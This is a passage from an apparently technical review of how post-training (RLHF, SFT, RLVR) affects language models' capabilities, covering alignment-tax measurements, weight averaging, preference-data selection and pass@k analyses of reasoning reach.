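Suppose that a base model answers 70 of 100 history questions correctly and its tuned version answers 58. A person rereads the tuned model's answers and finds four correct ones in the wrong format, which raises its score to 62. A prompt that asks for the period and the people involved before the answer raises it to 69. The base model has to be tested the same way, and if the new prompt raises its score to 74, the gap is five questions rather than one. Even that gap may not be lost knowledge, since the tuned model might answer more questions correctly with a prompt that nobody has tried.

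The grader can also reject the base model's answers, as with the word problems described earlier. To avoid this, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study of forecasting, compared base and tuned models by having both continue a series of numbers, instead of using the structured format of its main experiments. The result of this comparison therefore applies only to forecasts obtained that way.

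### The first measurements

Askell and colleagues tested for an alignment tax by comparing models' scores on standard test questions with and without a prompt that called for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The smaller models can't have lost any knowledge, because their weights were the same in both conditions. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, formatting details affected the scores far more than the prompt did.

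InstructGPT provided the best-known evidence of a tax from RLHF itself. In its first form, the RLHF model scored lower on many public language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues found the losses particularly clear when the prompt included worked examples. Their remedy was to mix pretraining into RLHF by adding a third term to the objective:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a text from the pretraining corpus, and γ sets the weight given to predicting such texts well. The KL penalty measures change only on answers to the prompts used in RLHF. If few of those prompts involve translating from French, the penalty does little to protect that skill. The added term continues to train the model on ordinary text of every kind. It reduced the losses in performance but did not remove them all.

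The cause of the losses is unclear. Worked examples show a model the required format, so if misunderstanding the format had caused the losses, they should have been smaller with examples, but they were larger. This suggests that the grader was not the cause, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost knowledge. Training on plain requests may have made it worse at picking up a pattern from examples.

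*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. The smaller models did worse on a wide variety of tests after RLHF, a decline the team calls a severe "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when they received only the question, and as well as before when they also received worked examples. RLHF also improved the programming of models already fine-tuned on code, which the team attributes to better instruction following.

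In the large models, the bonus disappeared once the base model was given examples of the task, so RLHF probably made existing knowledge easier to reach rather than adding any. Size alone can't explain the absence of a tax, because OpenAI still needed the pretraining mix even though its largest InstructGPT had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. The two teams used different data and recipes, and either could account for the difference.

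### GPT-4's exam scores

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from school subjects to medicine and wine. Outsiders have never been able to make this comparison. Each prompt looked like an answer key, with several solved problems and their explanations. The model wrote an explanation for the next problem and then chose a letter. This format was fair to the base model because a base model can continue such a document naturally.

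The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent. OpenAI concludes that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability. Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average, as this selection shows. The last column gives the percentages as numbers of questions.

| Exam | Questions | Base | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
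| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| Advanced Sommelier, theory | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% | +9 |
| MKSAP (medical self-assessment) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | about −34 |

The drop of nearly nine points in calculus is weak evidence of lost mathematical skill, because it amounts to four of the 45 questions. If one version was right and the other wrong on ten questions, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about one time in three. The RLHF model did better on the AMC 12, also a mathematics exam. Overall, scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13.

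The drop on the medical test is more likely to be real because the test has 1,080 questions. A simple calculation suggests that chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve, though across 28 exams, one or two such gaps are likely. The published average gives the medical test the same weight as the 25-question mathematics competition. Weighting every question equally puts the base model ahead by about 0.2 points, so the overall result is still a tie.

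OpenAI left essays and other free answers out of the comparison, explaining that its method for these probably favours a model that follows instructions. It had also mixed training problems from two mathematics benchmarks into the base model's pretraining data, so that model had some targeted practice in mathematics before tuning. Although the average scores were equal, the same report found that post-training clearly worsened GPT-4's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy.

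RLHF made a much clearer difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model scored only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it scored much better. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and one of the wrong options is the proverb that you can't. Proverbs are very likely text, so the base model's low score doesn't show that it lacks the facts. RLHF may have taught the model to answer the question instead of completing the saying, in which case it improved how the model responds without adding knowledge. OpenAI notes that it did not check the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions.

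### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

If RLHF moves a model too far from its starting point, developers can move it part of the way back. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind the URIAL prompt, studied this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on conversations and then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness by rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate that answer. The process repeats with the updated model.

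As the reward rose, scores in translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues measured these changes relative to the SFT model, so the changes reflect the effect of preference training alone.

They then compared ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added weights. Each protected the old skills at the expense of reward. The best compromise came from a simple average of the two models' weights:

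θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ_SFT + α · θ_RLHF

Model averaging combines the SFT model and the RLHF model without further training. It sets each weight in the network to a value between that weight's values in the two models, and α determines how close the result is to each. An α of 0 gives the SFT model, and an α of 1 gives the RLHF model. Nearly every other method lost more of the old skills for the same reward, or gained less reward for the same loss of skills.

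Lin and colleagues averaged the models from before and after tuning, but only in the layers nearest the input, and both the language scores and the reward improved. Averaging might instead be expected to recover half the old skill and lose half the new. They explain the result by treating a model's judgement as a vote among many features, each of which sometimes fails. If one model recognises a dog by its shape and another by its coat, the averaged model can use both features, and it is less likely that both fail at once.

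In a simplified model, suppose that each network relies on n features, that n₀ of these are shared, and that each feature fails with probability p. When the two tasks are similar, averaging changes the quantity that determines accuracy from

(1 − p) · √n to (1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + n₀)

If the networks share no features, the second expression is larger by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If they share half, the factor is about 1.15, and if they share all, there is no gain. The argument also requires the tasks to be similar enough that one network's features help with the other's task. Lin and colleagues suggest that this holds in the early layers, where a better representation of words helps with both translation and conversation. Their proof covers a classifier with a single layer of features, so it applies to a 26-layer language model only by analogy, though the experiments support the analogy.

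They also tried different mixing ratios for the early, middle and late layers and applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 in AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.10 to 9.32 per cent, and its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93. Common sense and translation improved by less than one point. These gains are modest, but they required very little compute. We can't tell from them whether preference training had erased knowledge or hidden it, since mixing in the old weights would repair either.

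A related method mixes the outputs of the two models instead of their weights. For each next token, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, combined the scores from an SFT model and from the same model with a small DPO-trained layer added:

h = λ · h_DPO + (1 − λ) · h_SFT

Setting λ above 1 amplifies the changes DPO made, much as a weaker KL penalty during training would have. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, raising λ from 0 to 2 lifted the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 5.4 to 31.0 per cent. On MT-Bench, which scores a model's answer to a question and then to a follow-up, the first answers improved from 7.43 to 8.51 out of 10, but the follow-up answers fell from 7.01 to 5.58.

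With the added layer, the other three models that Zhu and colleagues tested stayed above their SFT scores on the follow-up questions at every setting. An earlier method, which mixes the outputs of two separate models, lowered the follow-up score of one of these three, Llama 3.2 3B, from 5.53 to 5.30 at λ = 2. Ordinary DPO on all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights raised its follow-up score to 7.80. Strong preference training can therefore damage a skill that the preference test doesn't measure, but it doesn't always do so.

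### Which stages and which data cause the loss

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, look for the comparisons that do the damage, whereas the InstructGPT remedy and weight averaging do not change which comparisons are used. Their method, BALIGN, combines three measurements into a risk score for each pair of answers and discards the riskiest pairs before DPO.

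The reference margin is the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives the preferred answer, minus the same average for the rejected answer. Training changes the model's weights without teaching it much if it already strongly favours the preferred answer, but if it strongly favours the rejected one, reversing that takes a large change to the weights. Kim and colleagues therefore look for pairs with a margin near zero.

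The difference in length matters because DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens of an answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The total has then risen by 3 for the preferred answer and by 1 for the rejected one, which puts the preferred answer ahead by 2 even though every token changed by the same amount. Training can thus satisfy the objective through length alone, and the longer answer contributes more to the change in the weights.

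The third measurement compares a pair's vocabulary with that of general-knowledge, coding and mathematics data. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs with unfamiliar vocabulary change different parts of the model, and so interfere less with what it has learned.

To test each measurement separately, they sorted the pairs by risk, divided them into groups, and trained on one group at a time. When they sorted by reference margin, the loss in general ability was 0.08 points for the lowest-risk group and 0.37, 0.52 and 0.84 for the next three. Sorting by length difference gave losses of 0.38, 0.82, 1.77 and 1.35. Vocabulary didn't predict the loss, but the two groups with the least familiar vocabulary learned the preferences best. They report that BALIGN preserves general ability without reducing the alignment gain. They measure this gain by how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher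 probability, which can improve without the model writing better answers.

SFT may cause more loss than the choice of preference pairs. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained a pretraining checkpoint separately by SFT and by reinforcement learning, with mathematics as a target. On six general tests outside mathematics, two versions of SFT each lowered the average by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged.

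Such comparisons make it possible to assign changes to stages, at least roughly. The table adds the result for Rufus-Air, Amazon's eight-stage recipe.

| Work | Starting point | Training added | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | pretraining checkpoint | SFT | average falls by 4 to 8 points |
| *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | pretraining checkpoint | reinforcement learning | average about level |
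| Lin and colleagues | SFT model | preference training by rejection sampling | reading and translation fall |
| Kim and colleagues | reference model | DPO on the four lowest-risk groups, sorted by margin | average falls by 0.08 to 0.84 points |
| Rufus-Air | model after agent training | RLHF | each monitored test moves by at most 1.3 points |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | base model | all post-training | exam average rises by 0.3 points |

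The rows come from different models and tests, so their numbers can't be added up. But the largest average loss in the table comes from SFT, which fits Laubrock's finding that the loss on his authorship task arose during SFT. This doesn't mean SFT is harmful in general, because training on one subject is likely to harm unrelated skills more than training on millions of examples from many subjects. Among the preference-training rows, the clearest damage occurred in a three-billion-parameter model that its developers deliberately trained to increasingly high rewards.

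### Side effects of a shorter style

A tuned model can appear to have lost an ability because it now writes less. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) examined this with Qwen3.8-27B. The model already answers as an assistant, so the experiment measures the effect of further training, not the difference between a base model and an assistant. Han used SFT on 519 rewritten answers to make its Korean replies shorter and less formatted. The share of replies with bullet points fell from 97.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the median length from at least 1,329 characters to 152.

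Although the training data did not target financial warnings, the retrained model gave fewer of them. When users asked about investments, its rate of unprompted disclosures, such as a warning that they could lose their principal, fell by about 22 percentage points. To test whether the model had become less able to give these warnings, Han compared answers of similar length from the original and retrained models. The gap was only 3 to 5 points in answers of 400 characters or more and indistinguishable from zero in answers of 200 or fewer, so most of the drop came from the retrained model's shorter answers.

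Short answers can still include the warnings, however. Han also trained a version on answers from a model that had been told to include them, but left that instruction out of the training prompts. This version gave the warnings 59.7 to 82.1 points more often at every assigned length, and its answers were shorter than the original model's.

A second side effect concerned social bias. The test, KoBBQ, includes questions about people that the given text can't answer, so the correct response is "unknown". Training on the short style made the model answer such questions slightly more often, by 0.82 points on average over three runs. Training on the original long answers to the same prompts made it answer 1.53 points less often. The share of questions with a stereotyped answer is a product:

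stereotyped answers = rate of answering × share of those answers that are stereotyped

If a model answers 10 per cent of the questions and 60 per cent of those answers are stereotyped, it gives stereotyped answers to 6 per cent of all the questions. If it answers 12 per cent, that figure rises to 7.2 per cent even though the same share of its answers are stereotyped. Han found that nearly all the observed change came from how often the model answered. He cautions that this doesn't measure the model's underlying stereotypes, because the questions it answers also change with training.

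The disclosure result needs some caution. Han acknowledges that the stored records can't confirm which checkpoint produced each set of financial answers. His two automatic detectors also agreed much more on some checkpoints' text than on others'. The method is still useful for other studies of the alignment tax because a researcher can ask the original model for an answer of the same length before concluding that a shorter answer reflects lost knowledge.

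### Recall after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at finding facts that it already has. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared eight pairs of public models. Each pair has a version tuned to follow instructions and a reasoning version, which works through a problem before it answers. Both are tuned, so neither is a base model. The versions may also differ in several training stages, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the comparison alone can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

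One of their tests, MedConceptsQA, measures whether a model knows what medical codes mean. In one system, for example, code 57.95 stands for the replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter. An instruction-tuned model often answers immediately from memory and gets it wrong. A reasoning model typically narrows the code down from the chapter to the range 57.0 to 57.99, and then to the procedure.

Zhang and colleagues then used a structured prompt to tell both versions to work through the hierarchy. This should not have helped the instruction-tuned models much if they had lacked the facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MedConceptsQA for five of the pairs, by majority vote over three attempts.

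| Model pair | Instruction-tuned, direct question | Instruction-tuned, structured prompt | Reasoning, direct question | Reasoning, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.2 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 91.1 |

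The prompt raised every instruction-tuned score in the table and closed most or all of the gap. With the direct question, the instruction-tuned version had to answer at once, while the reasoning version could work through the problem first. Part of the original gap therefore came from thinking before answering. But the prompt contained no medical codes, so the additional correct answers must have come mostly from knowledge already in the weights.

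To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the other differences, Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. They used PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, and searched a large text corpus to estimate how often each fact appears in pretraining data. They trained the models on facts that never appeared in the corpus and that the model got wrong, then tested them on facts that appeared often but that the model got wrong in all three attempts. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, such as a person's birthplace or a book's author, so learning the training facts could not directly teach the model the test facts.

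After reinforcement learning, the smaller model answered 10.1 per cent of the test questions correctly and the larger one 7.05 per cent. After SFT on the same facts, they scored 0.96 and 0.64 per cent. The test used only questions the model had failed before, so a few correct answers could be luck, but luck would have raised the SFT scores equally. The improvement shows that some knowledge was already present but hard to retrieve. The remaining nine in ten questions may involve facts the model never learned, or facts that this training could not bring out.

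Zhang and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning produced the gain. The smaller model reached 2.40 per cent when it learned from a single batch of its own correct answers. It reached 9.62 per cent, close to the result of full reinforcement learning, when it repeatedly wrote new answers and learned from the correct ones, so most of the gain came from practising with new attempts. The feedback was based on correctness rather than human preference, so the experiment supports RLVR more directly than RLHF. Models trained to imitate a reasoning model's written solutions did worse. They reproduced its pattern of announcing a correction without abandoning the wrong answer, and some recalled fewer facts than their own base models.

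## Solving a problem in one attempt or in many

The exam comparisons so far mostly counted one answer per question, which measures reliability, or how often a model's first attempt is right. A model's reach is the set of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Training can raise reliability while reducing reach, so whether a base model or its tuned version scores higher can depend on the number of attempts.

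Someone who asks a chatbot one question depends on how often its first attempt is correct. A model that solves a problem in only some of many attempts is still useful when there is a way to pick out a correct one, as when a programmer generates a hundred versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. Success over many attempts also bears on whether training gave a model a new ability, because a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts already had some way of solving it.

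### How pass@k works

Researchers usually measure reach by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems with a chance of 0.1 per attempt. Its tuned version solves five of them with a chance of 0.8 and never solves the other five. Averaging over the ten problems gives these scores:

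| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 48% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50.0% |

The tuned model is four times as likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts and eventually solves twice as many problems. The formula has to be applied to each problem before the results are averaged. Applying it to the tuned model's average chance of 0.4 would give a success rate of almost 100 per cent at 64 attempts and hide the five problems that model never solves.

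Nobody knows p in practice, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a larger sample. They generate n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k answers would include at least one of those:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, if two out of ten answers are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 per cent.

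### Base and tuned models with twenty attempts

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. It scored them by pass@20 on GSM8K (school mathematics), Math-500 (harder mathematics), a version of Math-500 altered so that memorised solution templates fail, and MedCalc (medical calculations). The tuned versions had different mixes of post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

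On GSM8K without worked examples, the base model scored higher in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.7 points. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it scored higher in four pairs and lower in the other four. The table gives the pass@20 percentages for four pairs.

| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
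| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than on reasoning. But without examples, the smallest tuned model, Qwen3 0.6B, scored 84.8 per cent, while Kimi K2, with more than a thousand times as many parameters, scored 67.6. Kimi K2 is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic, so something in the set-up probably lowered the larger tuned models' scores. The cause may be the answer format, since the tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer as structured data, whereas the base models wrote freely and a small language model then extracted their answers.

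The sampling also favoured the base models. Munjal and colleagues sampled them with chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each attempt with a different first token and so produces twenty distinct attempts. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, which almost always selects the most probable token, so the twenty attempts will often be nearly the same. The tuned models' pass@20 may therefore be close to their pass@1, and the comparison is partly between one attempt by a tuned model and twenty by a base model.

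The choice of grading program also had a large effect on the scores. On Math-500, the base version of Qwen3 14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one program and by 0.8 under another. When Munjal and colleagues read some of the rejected answers, they found that one program had marked a correct fraction wrong because of the command used to typeset it. On the altered problems, the tuned version's score fell by 38 points under the first program and by 16 under the second.

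On MedCalc, the base models won in most pairs under all three prompts, and this result held up better when the prompt included a worked example. But some of the figures look wrong. The 3-billion-parameter base models of two different developers, SmolLM and Llama, have identical scores in six of the seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. All eight figures for the base Qwen3 0.6B with a worked example also match those for the base Qwen3 8B without one. Independent runs are very unlikely to produce such matches, so the tables probably contain copying errors. The preprint's record lists only the original version of 19 January 2026, with no correction.

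This leaves the study as good evidence that prompts, sampling and graders can reverse a comparison, and as poor evidence that tuning weakens reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning and the base model's reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran more careful experiments on RLVR, which uses a program to check answers and involves no human feedback. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they asked whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them better at problems they could already sometimes solve. They used the same prompt before and after training, with no worked examples and a sampling temperature of 0.6.

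In mathematics, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern, although training there usually started from a model that already followed instructions.

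Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several points during training. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The test problems in the middle columns come from the same collection as the training problems, and MATH500 is a separate test.

| Training steps | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
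|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the 821 test problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. Most of the loss in pass@256 therefore came after most of the gain in pass@1. On MATH500, the success rate over many attempts rose slightly at first.

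The overall percentages don't show whether the trained model solved different problems from the base model, so Yue and colleagues compared which problems each one solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it was trained from solved 19 of those. They also found that the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

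The paper concludes that the reasoning of current RLVR models stays within the bounds of the base model. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts.

A more recent study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), supports their account for easy problems. It collected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 randomly sampled attempts at each, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5 per cent. The study attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, but finds that longer training also modestly improves reasoning.

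### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a one in a thousand chance of being right on each attempt. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it would give the correct answer at least once on about 64 per cent of the problems. A base model whose wrong answers vary widely may gain more from luck than a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

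In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied misled judges) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained with RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more persuasive because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

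Rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning too. Suppose that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 per cent of the time, and that a model uses each in half of its attempts. Then 82 per cent of the right answers come from sound reasoning, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards sound reasoning. This does not hold for problems where a flawed shortcut gives the right answer just as often.

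The advantage did not appear on every test. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement even on the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva contains many physics questions and free-form answers, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. On two easier tests, the base model could reason correctly within a few attempts, which left little room for the trained model to do better.

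The researchers judged the reasoning with an eight-billion-parameter language model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand. The judge may still handle the long, explicit solutions that RLVR produces better than a base model's terse or untidy ones, and the study covers only one pair of models.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read solutions themselves. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had a valid solution to five of six, and the trained model to four of six. These counts suggest that luck doesn't explain all the correct answers, but six problems are too few to be sure for AIME, where luck matters most.

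Programming offers a better test because a wrong program is unlikely to pass a full set of checks by accident, but the evidence there conflicts. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models overtook the trained ones in programming as well. But Wen and colleagues cite reported results for AceReason-Nemotron, another RLVR model, that show a lasting lead over its starting model on a recent programming test and gains at up to 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain all of the starting models' success at high k, but the starting models don't always catch up.

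### Problems that the base model fails

If RLVR adds ability, the effect should be easiest to see on problems that the base model never solves. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested this with mazes, using a model that takes images and text. The base model found a valid route less than 1 per cent of the time when the route had more than two steps or more than one turn. After RLVR, the model could handle routes of about six steps and solved about 10 per cent of the mazes with two turns. It also failed at around eight steps or four turns.

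A success rate below 1 per cent doesn't by itself show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds on exactly 1 per cent of attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256. The two-turn mazes are stronger evidence because the base model consistently failed them, but only a very large number of attempts could distinguish a small chance of success from none.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for new mathematical abilities that an overall fall in pass@k might hide. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some of these became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before, so the total fell despite real gains.

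Some of the newly solved problems may have gone unsolved in the first test by chance. A problem that a model solves on average once in 500 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256, so solving it in a later batch may look like a new ability. Chen and colleagues examine this sampling noise separately, but their experiment with the training itself avoids much of it.

That experiment follows from the formula for pass@k. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the best estimate of its chance is 1/8, and

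pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

More practice on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can't noticeably increase the model's reach. It can still reduce reach on other problems by concentrating probability on fewer solutions. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Because there were no correct attempts to reinforce, training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, leaving more probability for other answers.

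They built a full method on this idea. It gives most weight to problems with no successes and ignores those the model already solves often. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a simple form of RLVR that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | New method, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | New method, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
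| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On the first three tests, the new method made the model more reliable but left its reach almost unchanged. Only AIME 2025 shows a large gain in reach, and because that test has just 30 problems, a ten-point gain means three more problems solved. The table is strong evidence that RLVR doesn't have to reduce reach, but weaker evidence that RLVR extends it. All the results come from one seven-billion-parameter model and one training set.

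### Whether longer training helps

Some defenders of RLVR say that the experiments stopped too soon. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training that would reconcile the conflicting results. Suppose a model begins 60 per cent of its solutions with a method that usually works, 39 per cent with a poor one, and 1 per cent with the best one. About 92 per cent of batches of eight attempts will not include the best method. Training therefore first favours the method the model already uses most, and the model's reach may shrink.

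As the probability of the familiar method approaches 100 per cent, each further success changes it less. If the model then happens to try the best method on a problem where the familiar one sometimes fails, the success can shift probability towards the best method, and reach would start to grow again. The derivation covers the choice of a single token, but a long solution involves thousands.

The argument depends on the rare method surviving the first stage of training. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, calculate that a solution whose probability is far below 1/N, where N is the number of attempts per problem, gets almost no reinforcement and is unlikely to recover. So more training can widen the range of problems a model can solve only if the model still occasionally samples rare solutions, or if developers change the training method to protect them.

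The available measurements fit that condition. In the run by Yue and colleagues, reach was still falling at 450 steps. Chen and colleagues saw the same decline on OlympiadBench and Minerva. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. However, Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training led to new kinds of solution. Wen and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues also acknowledged a loss of reach, as measured by pass@k.

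Training longer with the standard method seems a poor way to extend the range of problems a model can solve. In both experiments, stopping early preserved much of that range with little loss of reliability. Whether RLVR adds ability depends partly on what counts as a new ability. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts to solving it half the time, pass@k with a large enough k would show no new ability, but users would find that the model now routinely solves a problem it effectively couldn't solve before.

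### What these results can say about RLHF

None of these experiments used human preferences, so they can't show that RLHF makes models less able to solve hard problems. They are still relevant because RLHF can use the same algorithms and also learns from the model's own attempts. Both RLHF and RLVR aim to maximize the average score of single answers, so neither rewards a model for having a second way to solve a problem. RLHF could therefore plausibly also make models more reliable in one attempt but able to solve fewer problems in many. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies had long observed a loss of variety after RLHF, and that in RLVR such a loss directly lowers the chance of success over many attempts.

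RLVR rewards correct answers and so makes them more likely, which is why pass@1 rises. Training against a reward model may instead raise approval and leave correctness almost unchanged, as in the QuALITY experiment. If that training also reduced the variety of a model's answers, the model could solve fewer problems in many attempts without solving more in one.

RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, which the main experiments by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues left out. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. This result comes from one coefficient in one set-up, but it is a reason not to assume that the penalty preserves the base model's reach. The length of training may matter more. In their longest run, most of the loss of reach came late, so a short final stage of RLHF like Amazon's might reduce reach only a little.

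A direct test would compare the same model just before and just after RLHF, giving each version several hundred attempts at problems with checkable answers and plotting the whole curve from pass@1 upwards. The checkpoints this requires are public for InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade. Programming problems would suit the test best, because their solutions are the hardest to guess and their grading depends least on formatting.

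## Diversity of output: how much is lost, and at which stage

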